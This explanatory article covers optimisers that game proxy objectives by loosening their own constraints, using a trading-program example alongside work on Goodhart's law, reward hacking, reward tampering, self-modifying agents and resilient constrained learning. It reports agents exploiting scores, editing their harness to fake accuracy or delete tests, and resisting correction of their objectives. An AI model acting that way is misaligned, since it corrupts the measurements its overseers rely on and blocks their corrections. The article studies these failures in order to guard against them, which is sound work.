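# How optimisers exploit a proxy objective by loosening their own constraints

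## Proxy objectives, constraints and Goodhart's law

Optimisation means searching among many possible solutions for the one with the highest score. The score is usually a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. Designers add constraints to confine the search to solutions for which they trust the proxy. An optimiser that can change its own constraints may raise its score by loosening them, and finish with a solution that nobody wanted.

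Suppose an investment firm has a program that searches for trading strategies. The program runs each candidate through a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past prices, and keeps the one with the highest simulated return. The firm limits how much a strategy may borrow because borrowed money multiplies losses as well as gains, and the simulation leaves out many of the risks of heavy debt, such as lenders demanding repayment when the trader is least able to pay. The limit is set in a configuration file that the program can edit. A strategy that borrows far too much may well have the highest simulated return, and only the limit in that file prevents the program from choosing it.

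Let x be a candidate strategy. The firm's true objective, U(x), is profit in future markets at a risk it can bear. Nobody can measure U(x) while the search is running. The proxy objective, P(x), is the simulated return. The constraint is g(x) ≤ c, where g(x) is the amount the strategy borrows and c is the limit. The firm wrote the task as maximising P(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c.

A constraint is fixed if the designer sets it before the search and the optimiser cannot change it. It is adjustable if the optimiser can change the limit or something else the constraint depends on, such as how the program measures borrowing. The firm's constraint is adjustable, even if the firm thinks of it as fixed. Loosening is any change that lets through solutions the constraint would have rejected. It is dangerous because it can let through a degenerate solution, one that scores well on P but does poorly on U,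 or no better than doing nothing.

### Optimisers and reinforcement learning

An optimiser can be as simple as an algorithm that mutates strategies at random and keeps the improvements, or an analyst who tries variants by hand. It does not have to find the best solution. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) counts any search as optimising if it produces a sequence of candidates and tends to move towards those with higher scores.

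Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and stochastic if it draws the action from a set of probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the policy to raise the return the agent can expect.

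The trading program can be described in these terms. The state is the recent prices and current holdings, the actions are to buy, sell or borrow, the reward is each day's change in the simulated account's value, and an episode is one pass through the price history. The reward function, the formula that turns states and actions into rewards, serves as the proxy objective.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the general observation that proxies become unreliable under optimisation pressure, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by using the quantity of money as an intermediate target. Each country chose the monetary aggregate, or way of counting money, that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.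 Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The line came from his paper on the British experience, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version does not include Goodhart's later point that authorities have an incentive to show that they met the targets they set, and may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the result.

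"Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for favourable noise. For example, the trading strategy with the best backtest among a thousand ranks first partly by chance, and its real profit will probably be lower than its simulated profit.

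In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes towards extreme values of the proxy, where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may predict storm damage well until the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, above which it reads too low.

Causal Goodhart happens when intervening changes the relationship between proxy and goal. A developer who relies on a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they alter the wind and invalidate the model.

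Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second party with its own goals exploits the proxy. In the standard example, which may be legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras.

A borrowing limit works mainly against the extremal mechanism, because it keeps the search among strategies that borrow modestly, for which the firm has reason to trust its backtest. It does little about the regressional mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact metric, because the strategy that wins within the limit will still have been somewhat lucky. Causal and adversarial failures need other kinds of constraint. For instance, a program without write access to the price data cannot improve its backtest by altering the prices.

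Restricting a search does not always make it safer. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the regulator admits only states whose metric reaches a threshold, and this restriction creates the selection pressure. The borrowing limit can restrain the search because it applies to a different quantity from the one the program maximises. Once the program raises the limit, the score can keep rising as the search moves into the region where the backtest is least reliable.

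### Reward hacking and unhackable proxies

Machine learning researchers usually call such failures reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the true objective or even harms it. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two policies, π and π′, and write J_P and J_U for the return that a policy can expect under the proxy reward and under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there is any pair of policies for which

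J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_U(π) > J_U(π′).

An optimiser that moved from π to π′ would raise its score but worsen the outcome. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone (1 proxy point, 1 true point) higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together (0 proxy points, 2 true points). A proxy that gives points for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

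The second proxy also fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, earns 1.1 proxy points on average and provides 1.1 in value to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns only 1 proxy point but is worth 2 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if the two rank all policies identically. The abstract gives only the first case. A non-constant proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true objective does, or if the designer is indifferent between all outcomes. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Randomising lets a policy shift those frequencies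 by tiny amounts in any direction, and two non-constant linear functions that rank policies differently will disagree about some of these shifts.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that an informative unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem concerns only whether hacking is possible. A single misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the search is to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

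*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, gives a sense of how often optimising a proxy does damage. They generated small artificial environments (grids, trees, random decision problems), paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them, and optimised the proxies under increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward began to fall once the pressure passed some point. That figure reflects the mix of toy problems they sampled, so it should not be applied to trading systems or language models. They also derived a rule for stopping the optimisation early, which prevented the fall in every case. The rule requires an upper bound on how far the proxy lies from the true reward, and stopping early lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

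Other definitions require more than a single misordered pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, an existing way of doing the task under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. For example, average traffic speed is a fair guide to commuting time as long as people drive normally. A controller that optimises speed but leaves commuters worse off than under normal driving is hacking the reward. This definition suits the trading firm, whose obvious base policy is to leave its money where it is. The firm can check whether it has done worse than that, which is useful because reward hacking can be hard to see. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a large AI model that hacks its reward learns to look good under evaluation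 without meeting the aim behind it, and its performance on the task rarely collapses.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps optimising reward functions must prevent hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimisation. A constraint limits the set of policies. It will not usually make the proxy unhackable, because the theorem applies to any set that allows small variations in every direction, and a borrowing limit still allows them. But it can remove the policies on which the proxy and the true objective disagree most, if the designer puts the limit in the right place.

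Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument about very capable optimisers in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an agent that acts at random is harmless because doing serious damage takes competence. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes tends towards catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. They limit what the agent can do, which is broader than a rule about acceptable solutions, and their proof depends on conditions that real systems may not meet.

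### Hard and soft constraints

Designers enforce constraints in two ways. A hard constraint rejects violations outright: the program throws away any strategy with g(x) > c, whatever its simulated return. A soft constraint takes points off. The program then maximises

P(x) − λ · max(0, g(x) − c),

where λ is the penalty weight, the amount subtracted from the score for each unit of borrowing above the limit.

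The soft version subtracts a penalty of λ for each unit of borrowing over the limit. If one more unit adds more than λ to the simulated return, the program scores higher by borrowing it, so a small λ restricts borrowing only weakly. Designers use soft constraints anyway, partly because many search methods improve a solution in small steps. A penalty that grows with the violation gives these methods a direction to move in, while simply rejecting the solution does not.

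A constraint can be hard or soft regardless of whether the optimiser can change it. The borrowing limit is hard because the program discards every strategy that exceeds it, but the program can also rewrite the limit. The program cannot loosen a soft penalty if it has no way to change the limit, the penalty weight or the code that measures borrowing. Without that protection, a soft constraint gives the optimiser one more thing to loosen than a hard one does, since it can lower λ without changing c.

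## Ways a constraint can be loosened

The trading firm's borrowing rule, g(x) ≤ c, depends on the limit c, how borrowing is measured, which past prices a strategy is tested on, the penalty for a violation and which accounts the rule covers. An optimiser that controls any one of these can let in strategies the firm meant to keep out, without changing the others.

### Five kinds of loosening

The optimiser can lower the penalty for breaking a constraint, or break the constraint and accept the penalty. Suppose the firm subtracts 2 points from the score for each unit of borrowing above the limit. The program could cut this penalty weight to 0.1. If an extra unit of borrowing adds 3 points to the simulated return, the program could also leave the weight at 2, borrow the unit and still gain 1 point overall.

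The program can change the limit. The configuration file caps borrowing at one times the firm's capital. The program raises the 1 to a 3, so strategies with up to three times as much debt now pass.

The program can change how the firm measures compliance by recording the debt at closing time instead of the highest debt of the day. A strategy that borrows heavily every morning and repays by the evening then appears to have no debt.

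An optimiser can loosen a constraint by picking an easier test sample. Suppose a trading firm uses a program to search for profitable strategies, and rejects any strategy that loses more than a fifth of its capital during a backtest. If the program can choose the backtest's dates, it can move the start from 2007 to 2010, so that a strategy that would have failed in the crash of 2008 passes.

Finally, the optimiser can act outside its permitted scope. The firm allows the program to trade through one account, and the limit counts only the debt in that account. The program opens a second account and borrows there.

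A change to the limit, measurement, sample or scope loosens a constraint if at least one strategy that failed before now passes, even if others that passed before now fail. For example, moving the backtest from 2007–2015 to 2010–2020 removes one crash and adds another, which counts as loosening because some strategies newly pass, although others newly fail. A soft constraint deducts points instead of rejecting strategies, so a change loosens it if at least one strategy loses fewer points than before.

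A program that pays the penalty has not loosened the constraint by this definition, because it leaves the constraint unchanged, and the fault is that the firm set the penalty too low. Paying is on the list because it has the same effect on borrowing as lowering the penalty, and anyone who chooses penalty weights for training has to guard against both.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) sort similar changes differently. Their paper, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, studies language-model agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that runs the model, scores its work and keeps the records. They classify each bad edit by the operation it affects, such as evaluation or recording, and by which of seven obligations it breaks. Three of these obligations match kinds of loosening fairly well. "Measurement validity" fails when a measurement no longer supports the conclusion drawn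 from it. "Authorization and access boundaries" fails when the agent does or reaches something it is not allowed to. "Required-set completeness" fails when something required is missing, such as a deleted test. Their scheme has no separate category for moving a limit or lowering a price, and it also covers faults that have little to do with constraints, such as crediting a result to the wrong version of a program.

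Wang and colleagues require that an auditor be able to classify an edit by comparing the code before and after it, without considering what the model intended or whether the edit helped it. The same approach works for the borrowing limit, because raising it lets the same strategies through whether the program did so to cheat, by accident, or because it judged the limit too strict.

### Exploitation under unchanged rules

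Many of the best-known cases of reward hacking involve no loosening of constraints. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

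The Lego case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017), which describes training a simulated robot arm to stack one brick on another. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produced one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick, and counted the brick as grasped if it was raised above the table. While designing these rewards, they measured the brick's position from the wrong point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the brick over.

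The designers of the boat and Lego tasks had each left out a condition they needed, so the agents could exploit the objective without changing a limit, a measurement or a line of code. Locking every file would not have stopped the boat from circling or the arm from flipping the brick. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. The trading firm had the condition it needed but made the mistake of letting the program edit it.

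### Reward tampering

Loosening a constraint also differs from changing the payoff itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The definition covers two kinds of tampering, with the reward function and with the information the function receives about the world. It excludes "gaming" a reward function that the agent leaves unchanged.

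In their running example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. One number sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond, and the agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by stepping on a tile. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both numbers to +1 and delivers both rocks and diamonds. Wang and colleagues give a more direct example from a self-improving agent, in which a two-line edit replaced the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saved it.

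The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* puts test rewriting, reward tampering, and exploits of logs and cameras in a single class. All of them involve an agent altering its surroundings, but an auditor has to look for them in different places. If the program has overwritten its simulated return, rerunning the original backtest will expose the false number. If it has raised the borrowing limit, rerunning the backtest will give the same return, because the return was correct, so the auditor has to check whether the strategy should have been allowed.

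Loosening a constraint is harder to distinguish from rewriting the payoff when the constraint is soft. The penalty is part of the score, so a program that lowers the penalty weight loosens the constraint and rewrites part of its payoff with the same edit. If the constraint is hard, the program can leave the formula for P alone and change only which strategies qualify.

### Legitimate revision

Limits can be wrong, so somebody has to be able to correct them. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward is wrong at first because it favours collecting rocks. A user corrects it if the agent walks past them, so an agent that avoids the user can go on collecting rocks.

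Everitt and colleagues distinguish corrections from tampering by the conditions the user relies on. The user expects the reward function to end up matching the intended one if certain conditions hold, typically that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of those conditions fail. In the trading firm, managers who raise a borrowing limit they find too strict are making a correction, as long as the program has not rigged the evidence they used.

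The timing of changes to a constraint also matters. In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes checks for office tasks and uses them to improve an agent's work. One check, for example, recalculates a percentage in a report from the source data. The system may revise the checks between rounds but freezes them while the agent works against them. Otherwise, the researchers argue, an apparent gain could come from "a moved target" rather than from better work.

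### Hard cases

Suppose the firm lets the program choose its own limit, anywhere between one and two times the firm's capital. Any strategy that satisfies a lower limit also satisfies a limit of two, so searching over both strategies and limits is the same as searching over strategies with the limit fixed at two. The real constraint is therefore two times capital, and the program does not loosen it by choosing the top of the range. If the backtest is reliable only up to a limit of one, the firm made its mistake when it allowed higher limits.

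An agent might instead ask for a higher limit and get it. If a manager considers the request and could refuse it, the manager has revised the limit, even though the agent benefits. If the manager approves every request without reading it, the agent can in practice change the limit itself. The agent may also be able to steer the manager's decision, for example by showing only the backtests that favour more debt. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar worry about a system that gives traffic directions, which could satisfy its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of directing them well.

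Researchers have also tried designs that let a language-model agent tighten its tests but never weaken them, so any solution that failed before will still fail. The agent can still do harm by adding a test that its preferred solution passes and a better one fails, because the rule then prevents it from removing that test.

Feng and colleagues use a related rule while their system tests and repairs its checks, before it freezes them. Each repair must still agree with the label on every example where the previous version did, although revisions between rounds need not. Unlike a strict tighten-only rule, this lets the system relax a check that wrongly rejected good work. The labels come from language models whose accuracy Feng and colleagues did not measure, and they note that the rule enforces wrong labels as strictly as right ones.

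People loosen constraints too. Suppose an analyst requires each strategy to survive a simulated 40% fall in share prices. Her favourite strategy fails, so she reruns the search with a 25% fall, and the strategy passes. She was entitled to change the assumption, and 25% may be more realistic. However, she reconsidered it only because she disliked the result, and the strategy is no safer than before. If she has good evidence for 25%, she should also retest every strategy she rejected against a 25% fall, and judge the winner on data she has not yet used.

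### A working test

These cases suggest asking three questions about any change to a constraint.

1. Who can write the constraint? This includes its price, measurement, sample and scope as well as the limit, and it includes anyone who approves changes without checking them.
2. Did the change come before or after anyone saw the results?
3. Does the change raise the score without raising U, the true objective?

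The answer to the third question shows whether a change does harm. A change that raises the score without raising U makes the score less informative, regardless of who made it or why. But designers usually can't measure U during the search, so they also need the other two questions, which they can answer from file permissions and dated records.

Neither who changed a constraint nor when they changed it is enough to show whether the change was harmful. A program can predict without any results that more borrowing tends to raise simulated returns, so a limit it sets in advance may be no better than one it sets afterwards. A designer, on the other hand, may discover a real error only because a result looked odd. The worrying combination is a change that the optimiser made, or could have influenced, after seeing scores that the old constraint had limited. To find out whether such a change did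 damage, the designer needs a measure of U that the optimiser cannot alter, such as a test on later prices that were held back.

### Pass marks under No Child Left Behind

American schools are a documented case of people loosening a constraint where an outside measure existed. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, states had to bring all their students to a "proficient" level in reading and mathematics by the end of the 2013–14 school year, but each state decided what counted as proficient (Viadero, 2009, *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar*). A state could therefore raise its share of proficient students by teaching better or by lowering the pass mark.

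The federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compares these pass marks using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that the states do not control. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) illustrates the method with a state in which 70% of students pass the state's own test. If 70% of the state's students score 241 or higher on the NAEP, the state's pass mark is equivalent to a NAEP score of 241.

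*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) compared the marks for 2005 and 2007 in two grades and two subjects. Among states that had substantially changed their tests, the equivalent mark fell in 26 cases, rose in 12, and did not differ significantly in the other 20. In a follow-up report, however, Bandeira de Mello (2011) found that between 2007 and 2009 the marks rose in 21 of 34 such cases and fell in 5. From 2005 to 2009, they fell in 40 of 79 cases and rose in 25.

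States could set the constraint, which was their own pass mark, and they had seen earlier results. It is less certain that they lowered their marks to improve their scores. Mark Schneider, a former head of the agency, told Viadero that many states were clearly "changing the bar" as the deadline approached, but the agency did not allege that motive in its report. Some states had introduced new tests, which needed new pass marks anyway. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, objected that the mapping misleads if the two tests measure different things, and said that most states had not changed their actual pass marks.

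Between 2007 and 2009, 17 to 22 of 40 states that had kept comparable tests also reported a more favourable change in their pass rates than the national test showed, depending on grade and subject. This could be because teachers concentrated on the content of the state test, which would exploit the proxy without changing the rules.

In 2009, 35 of 50 states had a pass mark for fourth-grade reading below the national test's "Basic" level. In preliminary NCES figures for 2024, only 3 of 51 jurisdictions did. Virginia, one of the three, plans to raise its marks. *After criticism, Va. proposes two-year delay in raising school standards* (Virginia Mercury, 2026) reports that the state legislature's audit commission, based on its study, expects the higher marks to cut proficiency rates by about 21 percentage points in reading and 17 in mathematics.

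## Why an optimiser that can loosen a limit tends to do so

The argument that an optimiser will loosen its own limit, and do harm by it, has five premises.

1. The optimiser searches for the highest proxy score P, and its search includes changes to the limit.
2. The limit binds, meaning that it excludes at least one solution that scores higher than every solution it allows.
3. The optimiser scores solutions under the loosened limit, not the original one.
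4. Loosening the limit costs the optimiser less than it adds to the score.
5. The true objective U is lower at the solution the optimiser then picks.

If the first four conditions hold, an optimiser that searches well enough will loosen the limit. If the fifth also holds, loosening it does harm. Only part of this is mathematically guaranteed, and the rest depends on the system.

### An illustration

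The numbers in this example are illustrative. The trading firm has one strategy, and its program chooses only the position size x, which is the amount invested as a multiple of the firm's capital. At x = 0.5, half the capital stays in cash. At x = 5, the firm has to borrow most of the money it invests. The firm caps x at a limit c. For simplicity, neither cash nor debt bears interest.

The backtest shows an average return of 8% a year on each unit invested, so P = 0.08x. The true average, or edge, is only 2%, and the strategy's volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) is 20%. Volatility slows long-run growth because losses take larger gains to undo: an account that falls by half must double to recover. If the firm keeps its position at a constant multiple of its capital, the standard formula for long-run growth is the average return minus half the variance:

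U = 0.02x − ½(0.20x)² = 0.02x − 0.02x².

P rises with x without end, so the program always takes the largest position the cap allows.

| Cap c | Simulated return P | True long-run growth U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 40% | −40% |

Growth peaks at x = 0.5, so with the cap at 0.5 the program picks the best possible position even though it maximises the wrong function. With the cap at 1, the firm does no better than holding cash. With the cap at 5, the continuously compounded growth rate is −40% a year, so the account typically loses about a third of its value every year.

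### Finding the edit

An optimiser can loosen a limit without any concept of cheating. Suppose the program changes the position and the cap at random, tests each pair, and keeps the pair with the highest simulated return. Pairs with higher caps allow larger positions and are kept more often, so the cap drifts upwards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about reward hacking in general: a search that only keeps high-scoring outputs can end up concentrating on the scorer's mistakes.

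He gives an example from a language-model system whose standing instructions were repeatedly optimised. One change to the instructions raised the share of explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Real optimisers do not find every behaviour open to them. Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a method could in principle produce from those a particular search will discover. Suppose the trading program starts with both the position and the cap at 0.5, changes one setting at a time, and keeps only strict improvements. It discards a change that raises only the cap, because the simulated return stays at 4%, and one that raises only the position, because that breaks the cap. It will therefore never loosen the limit, although raising both together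 would double its score. If it also keeps changes that leave the score the same, it can raise the cap in one step and the position in the next.

### Nested feasible sets and the shadow price

Write F(c) for the feasible set, the set of all solutions that satisfy g(x) ≤ c. If the program raises the limit from c to c′, every solution in F(c) is also in F(c′), so the feasible sets are nested. Let V(c) be the highest value of P in F(c). The old winner is still available after the change, so

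V(c′) ≥ V(c) whenever c′ > c.

This holds for any proxy and any constraint of this form, but only for the best attainable score. A practical search may do worse in the larger set, for example because it has more solutions to look through in the same amount of time.

Some kinds of loosening, such as moving a backtest to another period, do not produce nested sets, so the best score under the new test may be lower. But an optimiser that can choose between the two tests can keep the old one, so the choice cannot lower its best attainable score.

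The inequality allows V(c′) to equal V(c). If the simulated return peaked at x = 0.3, a cap of 0.5 would exclude nothing better, and the program would gain nothing by raising the cap. Economists use the term "shadow price" for the rate at which V rises as a constraint is loosened, which is zero in such a case. In the illustration V(c) = 0.08c, so the shadow price is 0.08, or 8 percentage points of simulated return for each unit added to the cap.

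The shadow price also connects hard and soft constraints. The standard method for solving constrained problems gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which works like the penalty weight λ in a soft constraint. Under suitable conditions, the multiplier at the solution equals the shadow price, so the break-even penalty weight for the trading program is 0.08.

How far an optimiser will loosen a limit depends partly on how the shadow price changes as the limit moves. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) studies an agent that maximises its expected return while keeping other quantities above set thresholds. It proves that the best attainable return never falls as the thresholds loosen, and that this return is a concave function of the loosening, so each further unit of loosening adds no more than the one before. *Resilient Constrained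 Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) assumes the equivalent property for models trained on data and shows that it holds for many such problems.

With diminishing returns, the shadow price rises as the limit tightens. In the typical cases that Hounie and colleagues describe, the shadow price grows without bound as the limit approaches the point where no solution can satisfy it. An optimiser therefore has most to gain from loosening the strictest limits.

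A limit's shadow price measures how fast the proxy improves as the limit is loosened. The true objective may change at a quite different rate, so a high shadow price is not evidence that the limit is too strict. In the illustration, raising the cap c changes true growth at a rate of 0.02 − 0.04c, which is zero at a cap of 0.5 and negative above it, while the shadow price computed from the backtest stays at 0.08.

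### Scoring under the old limit or the new one

An optimiser gains from loosening a limit only if the score that matters is calculated under the loosened limit. Suppose the firm lets the program edit the configuration file but checks the final strategy against its own copy of the original cap. A strategy with x = 5 fails this check, so the program gains nothing by raising the cap to 5.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the closely related case of agents that can rewrite their own goals. In its model, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each course of events. At every step the agent acts on the world and may also replace the utility function it will use from then on. The paper compares three ways of valuing a plan.

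A "hedonistic" agent values each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that time. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent with a text interface, where a bug lets it submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. Once it does, it has no reason to play good chess, only to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

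An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but does not foresee that modifying itself will change how it acts. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees how its modified self would behave. The chess agent would recognise that it would win fewer games after installing the constant function. It values winning now, so it keeps its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent makes only harmless modifications, meaning that its modified self still acts optimally by the original utility function. They let the agent make any modification at any time, so the result also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

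The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, that it starts with an optimal policy, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee applies only to situations the agent actually reaches. A drawback is that an agent that protects its present utility function will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in it.

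In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. If it considers how changing the reward function would alter its later actions, its only possible reason to influence that function is to preserve it. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A variant that ignores how such changes would alter its later actions doesn't avoid the user or step on the tiles that set the rewards, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

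These theorems are about utility and reward functions, and whether they extend to a limit depends on whether the limit is part of the objective. Two versions of the trading program illustrate this. Both judge every edit by their present objective. The first program's objective is "the highest return among strategies with x ≤ 0.5". A strategy with x = 5 fails that objective whatever the configuration file contains, so the program has no reason to edit the file. The second program's objective is "the highest return", and the cap is a number that the trading software reads before it accepts an order. By this objective, a 40% return is better than a 4% return, and editing the file is a good way to get it. Judging edits by the present objective doesn't protect the cap in this case, because the cap is not part of that objective.

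The assumptions in the reward-tampering paper rule out this second case. Its result for agents that foresee their later changes requires that the reward function neither directly affects the world nor gives information about how the world will change, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. A cap that trading software enforces directly affects the world because it determines which trades go through. The 2016 theorem also does not cover an agent that reprograms the chessboard to report wins.

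Many simple search programs do not store the original objective. They run the backtest with the current configuration file and compare the numbers. For this argument, they behave like the hedonistic agent, even though they have no goals in any richer sense.

### The price of loosening

The trading program can raise the cap by editing a line in a configuration file. Its objective doesn't penalise this edit, so it will keep raising the cap. A designer can change this by adding a penalty for each increase.

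Hounie and colleagues developed such a scheme, called resilient constrained learning, because designers often do not know how strict a limit should be. For instance, an image classifier should recognise an object in a rotated picture, but nobody knows in advance how much insensitivity to rotation is useful. Demanding too much insensitivity makes the classifier worse at its main task, and some combinations of demands may be impossible to meet. Designers usually train the model many times with different limits. Resilient constrained learning instead lets the training process adjust the limits, with a penalty for loosening them that the designer sets.

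The designer chooses a function h that sets the penalty for each amount of relaxation. The penalty is zero at the original limit and rises more and more steeply with further relaxation. The optimiser then chooses the solution and the limit together to maximise the score minus h. It relaxes the limit as long as another unit adds more to the score than to the penalty, and stops when the marginal penalty equals the shadow price. Hounie and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium.

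An equilibrium provably exists, and there is only one if h curves upwards everywhere. In that case, the marginal price rises with relaxation while the shadow price falls or stays the same, so the two can meet only once. The training algorithm uses the Lagrange multiplier as a running estimate of the shadow price. Each round, it relaxes the limit further if the multiplier is above the marginal price and tightens it if the multiplier is below.

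Ding and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning, where the agent searches for a policy and its limits at the same time. Their version can also make a limit stricter than the designer's starting value. They prove that two algorithms converge to the optimal combination of policy and limits. One problem that motivates their work is dividing a fixed budget among several users when nobody knows beforehand how much each should get.

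In the illustration, let the price of moving the cap away from 0.5 be

h(c) = (k/2)(c − 0.5)²,

where a larger k makes relaxation more expensive. The marginal price is k(c − 0.5). Setting it equal to the shadow price of 0.08 gives the cap that the program will choose:

c = 0.5 + 0.08/k.

The relaxation equals the shadow price divided by k. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same formula for a quadratic penalty on loosening the constraints it uses to train neural networks.

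With k = 0.08, the program raises the cap to 1.5. Its simulated return rises from 4% to 12%, or 8% after the penalty, so the change looks like a clear improvement, but true growth falls from 0.5% to −1.5%. With k = 0.8, the program stops at a cap of 0.6, and true growth is 0.48%, close to the original 0.5%.

Growth stays positive only if k is above 0.16. The firm can calculate this threshold only if it knows the true edge and volatility, in which case it would not need the backtest. The right k also depends on how wrong the backtest is. If the simulated return were 16% per unit instead of 8%, the firm would no longer break even at a k of 0.16, because the program would raise the cap to 1.5 and growth would again be −1.5%.

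The shape of the price matters as well as its size. With a linear price, every unit of relaxation has the same price. Hounie and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the ordinary method of adding a fixed penalty to the objective. In the illustration, a linear price of 0.07 per unit would let the program raise the cap without end, and a price of 0.09 would keep it at 0.5. A small error in the firm's estimate of the shadow price could therefore determine whether the program loosens the cap without limit or not at all. With a quadratic price, a misjudged k moves the cap too far, but the cap still stops somewhere.

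Unconstrained optimisation and fixed constraints are the two extremes of this scheme. The optimiser ignores the limit if relaxing it carries no penalty, while an infinite penalty for any relaxation makes the limit fixed, provided that at least one solution satisfies it.

The equilibrium balances the proxy against the penalty for relaxing the limit, and neither includes the true objective. The method also relaxes a limit more when enforcing it worsens the proxy more. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) shows this for a quadratic penalty when training language models with a separate constraint for each example. Relaxing these constraints most is sensible if they are too strict, as may happen when a training example is mislabelled, but wrong if they worsen the proxy because they block an exploit. The cap of 0.5 greatly reduces the trading program's simulated return, but only because the backtest is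 wrong above that cap.

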